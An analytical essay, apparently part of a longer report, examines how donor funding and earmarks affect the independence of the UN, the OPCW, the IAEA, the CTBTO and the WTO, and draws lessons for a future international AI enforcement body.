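### China's Peace and Development Trust Fund

In 2016 China agreed with Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to give the UN $200 million over ten years through a new UN Peace and Development Trust Fund. Stimson Center's *China’s Emerging Financial Influence at the UN* describes the fund's two equal parts, one for work on peace and security and the other for the development goals that UN members set for 2030.

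The United Nations' *Steering Committee* lists the five people who oversee the fund. The chair is the secretary-general's chief of staff, then Courtenay Rattray. Three of the five represent the donor, the Chinese government, which gives it a majority: its ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, and one official each from the foreign and finance ministries. The fifth member, Li Junhua, is the UN's under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs. Li is Chinese, but the UN Charter forbids UN officials to take instructions from any government.

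The committee identifies the fund's priorities, ranks the proposed projects and monitors the results. Formally it only advises the secretary-general, who created it. In November 2024 it endorsed 22 projects with a total budget of about $20 million, the amount China pays into the fund each year (United Nations' *The Ninth Steering Committee Meeting*). At the same meeting Rattray and Fu agreed to extend the fund to 2030 at the same annual rate, as President Xi Jinping had promised in 2020. The extension should bring the UN about $100 million more.

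China's government hosted the next annual meeting in Beijing. According to the United Nations' *The Tenth Steering Committee Meeting*, the committee endorsed 19 projects worth $18.6 million in total. They covered peacekeeping, counter-terrorism, digital transport, AI for food security, and the governance of digital and emerging technologies in the least developed countries. Members also saw a presentation on a heart procedure developed at a Chinese hospital and toured a UN mapping centre in Zhejiang province.

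These records show that China has strong control over the fund. It supplies the money, holds most of the seats on the committee that ranks the projects, and could let the fund lapse if it disliked the results. The records do not show that China has used the fund to make the UN do anything its staff or other members opposed. The UN's accounts of the two meetings record no votes or rejected proposals, so outsiders cannot tell whether the UN has ever turned down a project Beijing wanted. Much of the approved work, such as training peacekeepers, is work the UN does anyway.

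Some observers go further and regard the fund as a blatant attempt to buy influence at the top of the UN, according to the Stimson Center. The Center does not name them, and several of the former American and UN officials it consulted admitted they had not followed the fund closely. These officials also said information about the fund's operations was hard to find, which is a fair complaint whatever its purpose.

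It would be hard to trace any deference towards Beijing to this money, because a secretary-general would have stronger reasons to avoid offending China. China has a veto in the Security Council, and its dues make up a fifth of the regular budget. The $20 million is only about 3% of its regular dues for 2026.

The fund could still have influence in two narrower ways. A small office with little money for new work may design its proposals to please a committee with a Chinese majority. A donor that pays for advice on governing new technologies can influence how officials in poor countries think about those technologies, years before their governments vote on any international rules. Both effects are plausible, but nobody appears to have measured either.

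In April 2026 the United States set nine conditions for paying more of its UN dues, Reuters reported. One was that the UN block China from putting tens of millions of dollars a year into a "discretionary fund" in the secretary-general's office. The report did not name the fund, but it was probably the Peace and Development Trust Fund. The amount and the office roughly match, although the secretary-general has less discretion over that fund than the word "discretionary" implies.

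Secretary-General António Guterres answered that American dues were "non-negotiable" and that UN reform was a separate matter, according to Arab News' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’*. It is unclear whether the UN has changed the fund since then. Financially, the UN would have come out well ahead by giving up $20 million a year in return for a large part of the American debt. But the trade would also have let one payer decide whose gifts the UN may accept. The UN could reduce Chinese control without singling out China by barring any donor from holding a majority on a trust fund's committee.

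### The American humanitarian agreement

Four months before it objected to China's fund, the United States had negotiated its own terms for voluntary money. On 29 December 2025 it promised $2 billion to UN-managed humanitarian funds, covering 17 countries and the UN's global emergency fund (United Nations' *Noon briefing of 29 December 2025* (2025)). UN officials later counted 18. In recent years the United States had given the UN $8 billion to $10 billion a year for humanitarian work, according to the U.S. Department of State's *More Lives Saved for Fewer Taxpayer Dollars* (2025).

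Most American humanitarian money used to go to separate agencies as project grants. Under the agreement, it goes into pooled funds managed by OCHA, the office led by the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher. *Inside US-UN plan to remake funding for humanitarian crises* (Lynch, 2026) describes this as a shift of power inside the UN. The UN's coordinators in each country decide how to spend the money, and the World Food Programme, UNICEF and the UN refugee agency, which used to get large American grants directly, have to compete for it.

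The United States kept control in other ways. It chose the countries and planned an agreement for each to ensure that aid matched American interests. It also attached "negative earmarks", which are restrictions on what a donor's money may pay for. OCHA set up new teams to give American officials more information about spending. The State Department warned UN agencies that they would have to "adapt, shrink, or die".

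Fletcher discussed the bargain in April 2026 at a Chatham House event published as *Aid, conflict and global leadership*. The UN had wanted Yemen, Somalia and Afghanistan on the list, but the Americans refused. Lebanon and the Palestinian territories were left out because Fletcher could not take American money for pooled funds there, which would have paid some organisations that the United States would not support.

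Even so, Fletcher called the money "less conditioned" than earlier American funding. The United States had previously chosen the organisations as well as the countries, and often gave more to those it felt closer to. Although it still chose the countries, it now left much of the choice of organisations to the UN. The UN's coordinator in Congo could fund whichever group was best placed to help, but could not send any of the money to Afghanistan, even if the need there was much greater.

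The size of the American contribution also weakens the protection that a pooled fund normally offers. All donors together gave about $1 billion to the UN's country funds in 2025, by InterAction's figures. According to OCHA, the December money tripled the pooled funding available in the countries it covered (Mishra 2026, *UN welcomes $1.8 billion US boost for humanitarian operations*). If so, the United States supplied about two thirds of the pooled funding in those countries. An American diplomat on an advisory board still has no formal power to award a grant, but a coordinator who ignores that diplomat's advice risks losing most of the fund the following year.

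Other donors bargain too. Fletcher told the Chatham House audience that, within the previous week, one of the UN's "most principled" donors had offered more money only if OCHA spent it on jobs in an expensive city in the donor's own country. Another had asked for three posts for its nationals. He named Norway and Denmark as the main sources of unearmarked, multi-year money, and said that every serious donor chooses which countries to fund.

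### The money Fletcher said he would refuse

In January 2026 the Trump administration announced much broader conditions on foreign aid. The Heritage Foundation's *State Department Must Stop Funding Radical U.N. “Humanitarian” Agency* lists the three rules, which cover abortion, "gender ideology" and diversity programmes. Earlier versions of the abortion rule had mainly affected private aid groups, but the new policy also applies to UN agencies. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* explains that the conditions bar recipients from providing services to transgender people or addressing some forms of racial and other discrimination.

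These rules did not apply to the $2 billion promised in December. Asked about future money, Fletcher said at Chatham House, "I cannot take that money under those conditions." He added that he lay awake wondering how many people would die because of that decision.

About a month later the United States promised another $1.8 billion, which the UN welcomed. It is unclear whether the new rules applied to this money. C-Fam, an American group that campaigns against abortion at the UN, wrote in *US Still Funds Worst of the Woke Overseas* that a British think tank had reported a waiver for OCHA, but C-Fam could not confirm it. If there was a waiver, the United States gave way, perhaps because only OCHA was ready to spend so much money on American terms. If there was none, either Fletcher gave way or the rules did not cover this agreement. The May pledge is therefore poor evidence that a UN official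 can refuse a large donor's terms and still get the money.

Refusing the money would hurt OCHA's relief work. *Trump administration pledges $1.8 billion more for UN humanitarian aid* (Lederer, 2026) reports that OCHA was seeking $23 billion for 2026 and that donors had supplied about $7.4 billion before the May announcement. By Fletcher's count, the first American payment had helped 14.4 million people in four months. A relief agency can usually name the people who will go without if it refuses money, so refusing is harder for it than for an office that writes standards or inspects governments, where the harm from a lost grant is less visible.

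Concentrating American money in one office may also make it easier for Washington to apply pressure in the future. An earlier administration had to negotiate with several agencies, each with its own board and other donors, to change how the UN handled reproductive health. If all American humanitarian money passes through OCHA, as the State Department intends, Washington can put its demands to one official. That official can also refuse on behalf of the whole relief system, so the change could strengthen either side.

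A dispute at the UN refugee agency shows how a donor can press an agency without attaching written conditions to its money. In September 2026 the agency's new deputy head, the former American diplomat Tressa Finerty, took leave soon after starting. American law restricts contact between former officials and the government, and Washington had not granted Finerty the waiver it routinely gives to others who join the UN. Several diplomats told Reuters that this was retaliation for the agency passing over the Trump administration's preferred candidate, Simon Hankinson of the Heritage Foundation. The State Department would not comment on the waiver, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN refugee agency sidelined in standoff with Donald Trump administration, sources say*.

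The agency made an appointment that its largest donor disliked, which is a sign of independence. This may hurt its fundraising, because the deputy normally helps to raise money from the large donors. American contributions fell from more than $800 million in 2025 to about $110 million by September 2026, but the dispute does not explain the drop. Most of it came before Finerty started, while the administration was cutting aid generally and moving what remained into OCHA's pooled funds.

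### Do earmarked projects perform worse?

The State Department forecast that pooled funding would save $1.9 billion compared with the old project grants. There is also statistical evidence that earmarked projects cost more to run.

Heinzel and colleagues measured the effect of earmarking on performance and cost in 7,571 projects approved between 1990 and 2020 by the World Bank, three regional development banks and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. They compared projects that had any earmarked money with projects that had none, adjusting for the country, the type of work and the year of approval. They measured performance by the lenders' own evaluations, which rated how well staff had designed and supervised each project on a scale from 1 to 6.

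At the World Bank, earmarked projects scored 0.06 points lower on average, as if six in every 100 had dropped by one grade and the rest had stayed the same. The gap in supervision costs was much larger. In a sample of about 3,090 World Bank projects, those with earmarked money cost around 1.5 times as much to supervise.

The researchers think earmarked projects do worse because staff spend more time reporting to donors and have less freedom to change plans when conditions change. But donors may also earmark money for projects they favour for political reasons, and those projects might have done badly under any kind of funding.

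To separate the two explanations, the researchers used the fact that donors prefer some types of World Bank loan to others. A project with a popular type of loan is more likely to attract earmarked money, whatever its merits. If projects with popular loan types also get lower ratings, earmarking is a more likely cause than donors choosing weak projects. This method, which economists call instrumental variables, gave results in the same direction.

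The method assumes that the type of loan affects ratings and costs only through earmarking. Earlier research had found that loan type does affect performance, so the researchers adjusted for how other projects with the same type of loan had done. That adjustment may not be enough. In their test, a remaining direct effect about 15% as large as the effect of earmarking would undo the result for ratings, and one about 6% as large would undo the result for costs.

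The lower ratings also depend on how the researchers measured performance. Earmarked projects were rated lower for the Bank's own work, but they were not clearly worse at achieving their objectives. The ratings gap disappeared when the researchers counted "moderately satisfactory" projects as successes. Among the five lenders, the gap was statistically clear only at the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The Caribbean bank supplied only 14 projects, too few to support a conclusion, and earmarked projects scored slightly higher at the agricultural fund.

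The cost result is more useful to someone designing an international body because the difference is large, although it is statistically weak in at least one version of the analysis. It may also help explain why the rating gap is so small. The Bank spent more on supervising earmarked investment projects, perhaps enough to prevent some of the harm. It could do less of this for loans that go straight into a government's budget, where ratings seemed to drop more.

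The researchers counted any project with some trust fund money as earmarked, so these estimates cover a broad mix of projects. A dam that got a small grant for an environmental study falls into the same group as a programme that donors paid for entirely. If strict earmarks do more harm than light ones, the average does not show the difference. The researchers also suspect that they underestimate the total harm, because fundraising and donor relations burden the whole organisation as well as single projects.

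### How donors respond to performance and politics

Donors may earmark more money for bodies that are already well run. Those bodies would then tend to have both high ratings and a lot of earmarked money, which could make it look as though earmarks improved their work. Heinzel and colleagues avoid most of this problem because they compare projects within the same lender.

Heinzel and colleagues note that the donors that care most about performance tend to be more interested in earmarking, so an organisation that wants more independence may not be able to win unrestricted money through good work alone. A body that performs well could grow while controlling a smaller share of its own budget.

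Donors' politics also affect how much they earmark. The Global Observatory's *Beyond Trump* summarises a study of 37 wealthy donor countries from 1990 to 2020. On average, far-right governments gave international organisations about 30% less earmarked money than other governments did. One might have expected them to give more, since an earmark lets a government pay for the work it likes without supporting the rest.

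The researchers think part of the reason is that UN bodies will not accept some projects. Most have mandates that require them to respect human rights and treat people equally, so they cannot run a project that helps only one religion or nationality. They also cannot make aid depend on a government's promise to take back migrants. Governments that want such projects often pay for them directly. Austria's Freedom Party, for example, wanted to tie the country's own aid to agreements on returning migrants.

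If this explanation is right, an organisation's mandate limits what donors can buy from it. But the 30% gap is weak evidence for the explanation. Far-right governments may dislike foreign aid or international bodies, in which case they would give less even if the UN accepted every condition. Payment records don't show whether an organisation refused an offer or a government never made one.

Far-right governments have also used earmarks within the limits of these mandates. They have given less to the UN refugee agency and more to the International Organization for Migration, which has the broader task of managing migration. When they fund the refugee agency, they are much more likely than other donors to pay for returning migrants to their home countries, which is not one of the agency's main aims.

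Neither of these studies measures whether a body will act against the wishes of a government that funds it, which is the kind of independence that matters for a world AI enforcer. Heinzel and colleagues rate the management of development projects. The study of far-right governments tracks funding, so it cannot show decisions that a donor opposed, or projects that staff never proposed because they expected no donor to like them. An AI inspectorate could be well managed and well funded and still never investigate its main donor.

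The comparison with core funding is also limited because wealthy states influence projects paid for from the World Bank's core resources too. These projects avoid a single donor's reporting rules, but votes at the Bank depend largely on the capital each country has paid in, which gives the United States and other rich members a large say over core money. The lower ratings of earmarked projects are therefore evidence of the harm done by extra contracts, but they provide little evidence about a body where every member had an equal vote.

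### The defence of earmarks

Defenders of earmarking argue that it brings in money that organisations would not otherwise get. The broad trend supports them, since core funding for development organisations stayed roughly level between 1990 and 2020 and the growth in total funding came from earmarked money. Fletcher made the same argument about the American agreement, saying that the choice was between $2 billion and nothing.

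We cannot tell from a flat trend in core funding how it would have changed if earmarks had not been available. Rich members of the WHO kept dues frozen for decades while they funded the work they preferred through gifts. Without that option, they might have accepted higher dues to avoid a WHO too weak to fight epidemics, or they might have taken the money elsewhere, as the Gates Foundation probably would have done. Heinzel and colleagues do not answer this question.

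The answer probably differs between donors. The Trump administration would be very unlikely to give the UN $2 billion to spend as it liked, while Sweden and Belgium have policies to limit earmarking as much as possible. An agency that refused all earmarks would lose a great deal of money from donors like the United States and might gain a little from donors like Sweden and Belgium. This is a reason to negotiate with each donor separately, though few agencies can risk offending a large one.

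Earmarks also help governments account for public money at home. A minister can tell parliament which clinic an earmarked grant built, but can't do the same for core contributions, because they go into a common budget. Voters seem to care about this. Research on public opinion in donor countries has found that people prefer earmarked contributions when they worry about how an organisation will spend their taxes.

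Higher supervision costs do not refute this argument, because a donor that asks for closer monitoring should expect to pay for it and might think it worth the money. But at the World Bank, the extra spending came with lower marks for supervision, which suggests that much of the additional work met the donor's need for reports and did little for the project.

A well-run pooled fund can give taxpayers some of the same information at lower cost. OCHA's online system now shows where its money goes, and a government can use it to tell its parliament what a common fund achieved. The government loses some political credit, because it cannot point to one clinic as its own. Governments that care mainly about results should find this easier to accept than governments that want to be seen giving.

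An earmark also makes the organisation more accountable to the donor government's voters and less accountable to its other members and to the people who receive the aid. A fund whose board includes recipient countries spreads accountability more widely, which is one advantage of the Global Environment Facility.

The case for earmarks is probably strongest when members cannot agree. Donors' aims diverged after the Cold War, and it became harder to win support for new work from the shared budget. Earmarks let a few willing governments pay for a programme without waiting for everyone else. The comparison of project ratings is little help in judging this argument, because if members would never have paid for a project together, the alternative to earmarking is no project. For example, a vaccination programme that costs more to supervise is still worth having if the children would otherwise go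 unvaccinated.

Governments can also use this freedom for purposes that most other members would vote against. Finland has funded reproductive health work through international bodies partly to slow population growth, and reviewers from other donor countries criticised that goal as incompatible with a rights-based approach to aid. The organisations can still run good clinics, because their mandates govern how they treat patients whatever the donor's motive. But this protection depends on officials who are willing to turn down funding, and Global Observatory contributors expect it to become harder to refuse money as budgets shrink.

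A mandate would protect a world AI enforcer less well, because a donor could distort its work even by funding only tasks within that mandate. Suppose a government offered money for extra inspections, but only of data centres in a rival country. The enforcer would get more money, the government could show its taxpayers what they had paid for, and nobody would have to wait for a deadlocked council. But even if each inspection were carried out carefully and honestly, the enforcer would be looking for violations mainly where one donor wanted it to look, and the rival would have good reason to stop cooperating.

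## Funding pressure on inspectors and judges

International inspectors and judges sometimes have to find against the governments that pay them. The United States pays the largest share of dues at four bodies that do this work: the chemical weapons inspectorate, the nuclear inspectorate, the organisation that watches for nuclear tests, and the World Trade Organization. It has used its money at each of them, with different aims and results.

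### The removal of José Bustani

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires states that have them to destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they do and inspects commercial chemical plants. Its first director-general was José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat. In May 2000, a year early, members renewed his term by acclamation until May 2005.

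In January 2002 the United States began trying to remove Bustani. *Chemical Weapons Convention Chief Removed at U.S. Initiative* (Brugger, 2002) reports that it first privately approached Brazil, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. Bustani recalled in the Star-Advertiser's *To ousted boss, arms watchdog was seen as an obstacle in Iraq* that John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, came to his office and gave him 24 hours to resign, but he refused.

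The United States paid 22% of the OPCW's dues. An OPCW official told Brugger that Washington had made "implicit threats" to stop paying. The *Summary of Meeting Between Ambassador Don Mahley and U.S. Staff Members* (2002), a set of informal notes on a talk the American ambassador gave to the OPCW's American staff on 18 March, describes an explicit threat. According to the notes, Mahley said that if Bustani stayed, the United States would withhold the second half of its 2002 dues, all of its 2003 dues, a voluntary contribution and its payments for inspections of its own weapons. He said it was prepared to "bring the Organization down". The notes are second-hand, but a news agency report in the Sun Journal also describes a threat to withhold dues and the fears it raised of the OPCW's collapse.

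Four days after Mahley's talk, the United States asked the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council to call for Bustani's resignation. The motion got 17 votes in favor and 5 against, with 18 abstentions, and failed because it needed votes from two thirds of all Council members. Washington then called a special session of the full membership. On 22 April that session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

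The rules of the special session helped the United States, because a motion needed only two thirds of the votes cast for or against. If 18 of the 43 abstaining states had voted against the motion, Bustani would have kept his job. The threat to the budget could therefore succeed by making his supporters nervous enough to abstain, even if it convinced no government that he was a bad director-general.

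Unpaid dues also affected who could vote. Of the 113 states that attended, 15 had no vote because they were behind on their own dues. Others paid in the last days before the session. Brazilian newspapers alleged that the United States had paid some of these dues in return for support, and the State Department denied it, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002).

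Bustani told the members that they could afford to defy the threat. In OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he said that the American share of the year's budget was €12 million and that half of it had already arrived. "Is the OPCW's independence this cheap?" he asked. The missing €6 million was about a tenth of the budget, and the other members could have covered it by paying roughly 14% more that year. But that figure understated the risk, because if Washington meant what Mahley reportedly told the staff, the OPCW also stood to lose more than a fifth of its income in every later year.

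We cannot tell how many votes the threat changed. The governments that joined the first approach to Brazil had complaints of their own and might have voted against Bustani anyway. But according to the notes of Mahley's talk, the European Union had told Bustani to resign for the good of the organisation because the United States would not back down. A government could want him to go for that reason without having lost confidence in him.

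### Bad management, Iraq or too much independence

In *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, Mahley (2002) accused Bustani of overspending, damaging staff morale and ignoring the Executive Council. An American official told Brugger that the last straw was Bustani's attempt to remove his Australian deputy, John Gee. Some independent observers agreed with some of these criticisms. Trevor Findlay, who ran a British research centre on arms control verification, called the American campaign "ham fisted" but thought the OPCW's management needed much improvement.

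The OPCW's finances were in trouble. It overspent by $2.8 million in 2000 and carried out only 200 of the 293 inspections it had planned for 2001. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2002), an audit for the US Senate, found that the OPCW's budgets overestimated income and underestimated staff costs. They included dues from states that had not paid for years, although auditors had been asking for more realistic forecasts since 1998. But some of the missing income was money that the United States owed for inspections. Bustani also blamed members for approving budgets too small for the work they had ordered. The United States was therefore partly responsible for the cut in inspections that it held against Bustani.

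Bustani thought the real reason was that he treated all members alike. He said he had insisted on the same access for inspectors in every country and had refused to give one member, which he did not name, copies of every inspection report. He was also trying to persuade Iraq to join the Convention, which would have let OPCW inspectors in while the United States was moving towards war. Washington's list of complaints included his offer of OPCW inspectors for the UN's work in Iraq, so Iraq was at least part of the quarrel, although an American official called the idea that it was the motive "silly".

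Bustani's conduct also weakens his claim to have defended the OPCW's independence. On 5 April he wrote to all members that he would give no special treatment to the states that paid most of the budget. On the same day, according to Mahley, he privately offered to let the United States choose the next deputy director-general if it dropped the special session. The United States refused and read the offer aloud to the other members. If Mahley's account is accurate, the pressure had already led Bustani to offer the OPCW's largest contributor control over a senior appointment.

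After the dismissal, the United States provided an extra $2 million, partly to restore inspections. It put the money in a trust fund for activities that it and the OPCW agreed on. The OPCW regained its funding, but the United States now had a say in how some of it was spent.

### What the tribunal decided

Bustani took his case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from the staff of many international bodies. The OPCW argued that the tribunal had no jurisdiction because the dismissal was a political decision. In July 2003, the tribunal rejected this argument in *Judgment No. 2232*, holding that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision even when the motives are political.

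The judges found that member states had given "extremely vague" reasons for dismissing Bustani and had offered him no procedure in which to defend himself. They reasoned that a fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure, and that this protection would be worthless if members could end the term whenever they liked. They held that members could dismiss a head early only in exceptional cases such as grave misconduct, and only after an independent and impartial body had heard the head's defence.

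Bustani had also argued that members misused their authority by giving in to the American threat over dues. The judges recorded this argument but did not rule on it, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful. The judgment protects the head of an organisation from sudden dismissal, but it does not settle whether a state may use its dues to demand a dismissal.

The tribunal set the dismissal aside and awarded Bustani his lost salary up to May 2005, €50,000 for moral injury and €5,000 in costs. He had asked for €1 million for the moral injury and promised to give it to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. He had not asked for his job back, and members had appointed a successor a year earlier. The OPCW had to pay the award from its own funds, so all its members bore the cost, including those that had voted to keep him.

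Rigg, a former OPCW official who resigned over the affair, thinks the organisation was vulnerable because it had no significant reserves and its head lacked the legal protection that auditors-general usually have. The judgment partly corrected the lack of legal protection. The members would have had to fund any reserve.

### When the inspected state pays

Most of the OPCW's income comes from dues, but Articles IV and V of the Convention also require states with chemical weapons to pay for destroying the weapons and the plants that made them, and to reimburse the OPCW for inspecting the work. This "possessor pays" principle spares other countries the cost of dealing with weapons they never had.

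The two largest possessors, the United States and Russia, tried to keep the bill small. Kelle (2007), in *From Paper to Reality*, describes a long argument over what an inspector's day costs. Members eventually agreed to divide the annual salary by 365. For example, an inspector who earns €73,000 and works 220 days a year would cost the OPCW about €330 per working day, but the charge would be €200. The possessors also agreed to pay for eight or ten extra inspector-days per inspection, to cover planning and report-writing. The shared budget covered whatever they did not pay.

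They also paid late, often by several years. From 1997 to mid-2002 the OPCW's budgets counted on $26.1 million in reimbursements, but it billed only $15.5 million and collected $13.5 million. By June 2002 possessor states owed more than $2 million, including $1.4 million from the United States. GAO found several innocent causes: the OPCW sent bills late and with mistakes, destruction plants opened behind schedule, and both governments had trouble finding the money in their budgets.

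There is little sign that these states were inspected less because they paid for inspections, though paying could have given them leverage over their inspectors. The Convention requires inspectors to be present wherever a state destroys chemical weapons, so a state that kept them out could not meet its obligation to disarm. The unpaid bills did more damage to inspections of commercial chemical plants. The OPCW gets no reimbursement for those and cut them first when money ran short. In 2001 it carried out 57% of its planned industry inspections and about 78% of those planned at weapons sites.

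Even if every inspected state pays honestly, an inspection body short of cash has a reason to favour inspections that bring in money over those that don't. The OPCW cut back on visits meant to detect new weapons programmes, while it continued to watch states destroy weapons they had already declared.

Income from this rule also shrinks as disarmament succeeds. American reimbursements fell from €3.5 million in fiscal year 2018 to €352,000 in 2019, compared with more than €14 million a year in dues, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* (2021). The United States destroyed its last declared chemical weapons in July 2023.

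The rule failed when the possessor would not pay. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, during its civil war, and told the OPCW that it could not afford disarmament. Other governments paid, mainly through trust funds. One fund supported the team that checked Syria's declarations and the mission that investigated reports of chemical attacks. The United States was a major donor while opposing President Bashar al-Assad's government, and Syria and Russia dismissed the findings as biased.

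Donors had chosen to fund a search for violations in one country, but the violations were real. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz 2026) notes that Assad kept using chemical weapons after the OPCW had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. Since Assad's fall in December 2024, the new Syrian government has worked with inspectors to clear up what was left. Earmarked money from an adversary made it easy for Syria to attack the investigations, but it is not evidence that the investigators were wrong.

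### A nuclear inspectorate with little room to grow

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. This work, called safeguards, involves roughly 3,000 visits a year to nuclear sites and other locations. Members fund it through the IAEA's regular budget, and inspected states do not reimburse the agency. In the mid-2020s, the regular budget was somewhat more than €400 million a year. Safeguards took more than a third of it, and the United States' required contribution was about a quarter of the whole budget.

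In 1982 the United States withheld money from the IAEA over its treatment of Israel. Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards the year before, and in September 1982 IAEA members narrowly voted to reject the credentials of Israel's delegation to their annual conference. The American delegation walked out, and the United States suspended its participation and payments. Congress barred further money until the IAEA confirmed that Israel could take part fully. The director-general, Hans Blix, gave that assurance in early 1983, and the United States came back and paid.

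Washington got the assurance it had asked for within months, but the IAEA gave up little. Members had rejected Israel's credentials for one session and had not ended its membership, so Blix could give the assurance without reversing any decision. The threat concerned Israel's seat at a conference, not what inspectors could examine or report.

The large payers have restricted the IAEA more by limiting its budget growth. From the mid-1980s until 2003, they let the budget rise only about as fast as prices. During those years, inspectors discovered that they had missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, took on the nuclear sites of the former Soviet republics, and gained new powers to look for undeclared activities. Mohamed ElBaradei, who succeeded Blix, often compared the cost of safeguards with the budget of Vienna's police force.

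These payers were probably not trying to weaken nuclear inspections. They applied the same rule to most UN agencies, coordinating through the Geneva Group, a club of large contributors. Developing countries also resisted spending more on safeguards unless the IAEA spent more on helping them use nuclear technology. In 2003, after the United States led a campaign for it, members agreed to a substantial real increase, mostly for safeguards.

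That increase came in the year of the sharpest dispute between the IAEA and the United States, its largest contributor. In March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that documents the United States had passed on about Iraqi purchases of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The Bush administration later tried to deny ElBaradei a third term, with Bolton leading the effort, as he had against Bustani. The administration found almost no support and gave up in June 2005. The IAEA and ElBaradei won the Nobel Peace Prize that October.

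Bustani and ElBaradei both disagreed with the United States over Iraq, but only Bustani lost his job. Washington does not seem to have made its IAEA dues depend on ElBaradei's departure. It needed the inspectors in Iran, and the failure to find the expected weapons in Iraq had made ElBaradei look right. European governments also wanted to keep ElBaradei, while several had helped remove Bustani. The comparison suggests that a state needs other members' consent, or at least their indifference, to use its dues against an official.

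### Extra money for Iran and experts on loan

The IAEA's regular budget has left little room for sudden new work, so the agency has relied on donations. In November 2013 Iran agreed with six powers to limit its nuclear programme temporarily, and the IAEA needed about €6 million for the first six months of extra inspections. More than a dozen governments supplied most of it. The full agreement of 2015 made the extra cost permanent, and the IAEA estimated it at €9.2 million a year. In August 2015 Yukiya Amano, then the agency's director-general, warned that the money for existing monitoring would run out by the end of September.

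Governments paid in time, but the warning showed that a few donors could have interrupted the closely watched inspections in Iran by not paying. They had a strong reason to pay, because the powers that negotiated the agreement needed the inspectors to show whether Iran was keeping to it.

That reason became weaker for the United States when President Trump took office and attacked the agreement. In October 2017 he refused to certify it to Congress. The IAEA contradicted the case against Iran by reporting that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments, and it continued to report this after the United States left the agreement in May 2018, until Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019. The monitoring also continued, with voluntary money from other governments. Inspectors could therefore report findings that their largest funder disliked, even though they depended partly on voluntary contributions.

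Iran did far more than any donor to end the monitoring. It reduced inspectors' access in February 2021, removed cameras in June 2022 and suspended cooperation after the Israeli and American attacks of June 2025. An inspectorate with guaranteed income would have faced the same restrictions.

Governments also lend the IAEA "cost-free experts", whose salaries the governments pay. The United States set up the first national programme to support safeguards in 1977, and more than twenty governments now have one. The IAEA gets specialists it could not otherwise afford. Few people outside the nuclear-armed states know what a bomb design looks like, so some of the knowledge inspectors need is hard to get without those states.

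An expert on loan from a government formally answers to the director-general, but usually has a career to return to at home. The government also chooses which skills to offer, so the IAEA may find it easier to do work that donors have thought of than other work. The greatest danger is that an expert passes on what inspectors learn, or that the inspected state believes this is happening.

Governments lent and paid most of the inspectors on the UN commission that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the commission to eavesdrop on Iraqi security forces. Iraq had already stopped cooperating and had its own reasons for keeping inspectors out, but the reports seemed to confirm its accusations of spying. When the Security Council created a new inspectorate that December, it required the staff to be UN employees. The UN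 paid them out of Iraq's oil revenue rather than from government donations.

### The test-ban inspections Washington would not fund

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides two main ways to catch a secret nuclear explosion. More than 300 monitoring stations around the world detect shock waves and sound, and sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. If they pick up something suspicious, members can send inspectors to search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres. The treaty is not in force because nine states whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. A preparatory commission in Vienna, usually called the CTBTO, already runs the stations and trains inspectors with dues from the states that have signed the treaty.

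The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, and President George W. Bush did not want to revive it. In August 2001 the Bush administration told the CTBTO that it would keep paying for the monitoring stations but would no longer fund or take part in on-site inspection work. Inspections accounted for only a small part of the American dues.

Since dues go into a common budget, this turned a shared obligation into something close to an earmark. The United States kept the part of the system that would be useful to it whatever happened to the treaty, because the stations send it data from countries where it could not easily put its own instruments. Inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force, so a government that opposed ratification had little reason to pay for them.

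The refusal slowed the work but did not stop it. The other signatories paid for a large practice inspection at a former Soviet test site in Kazakhstan in 2008, and for another in Jordan in 2014. The Obama administration, which supported the treaty, sent American experts back to the inspection work after about eight years away. The effect of the American refusal is hard to isolate because the treaty had not entered into force, which gave every government a reason to put off spending on inspectors who could not yet be used.

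On-site inspections can look for evidence that the monitoring stations miss. When North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2009, the stations recorded the shock but found no radioactive gas that would have proved the explosion was nuclear. Inspectors at the site could have looked for that proof. In 2019 and 2020, American officials suggested that Russia and China might be carrying out very small nuclear tests, which the stations can miss. The treaty's main tool for settling such suspicions is on-site inspection, which the United States had once declined to pay for.

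### The World Trade Organization's judges

Until 2019, a government that lost a trade dispute at the World Trade Organization (WTO) could appeal to the Appellate Body, a standing court of seven judges. The judges served four-year terms, and three of them heard each case. American administrations of both parties complained that the court imposed obligations states had never accepted, especially by restricting tariffs on goods sold at unfairly low prices. From 2017, the Trump administration blocked every appointment to the court.

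By late 2019 only three judges remained, and the terms of two were due to end on 10 December. In November the United States also refused to approve the WTO's next two-year budget, complaining about the pay of the part-time judges and about judges who stayed on to finish cases after their terms. Without a budget, the WTO would have had no authority to spend from 1 January. In early December members agreed on a budget of about 197 million Swiss francs for 2020 alone. It allowed only 100,000 francs for the judges' fees, a small fraction of the usual amount.

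WTO rules gave the United States much more power over appointments than over money. Members appoint judges by consensus, so one objection can block an appointment. They can adopt a budget by a two-thirds majority that includes more than half of all members. The United States paid less than 12% of the dues and could have been outvoted. But members almost always decide budgets by consensus too, and few wanted to break that custom to protect the pay of judges who would soon be unable to take new cases.

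The blocked appointments would have closed the court even without a budget dispute. From 11 December it had one judge and needed three to hear an appeal, a shortage that more money could not have fixed. If the United States had allowed new appointments and only objected to the pay, other members could have outvoted it or found the money later.

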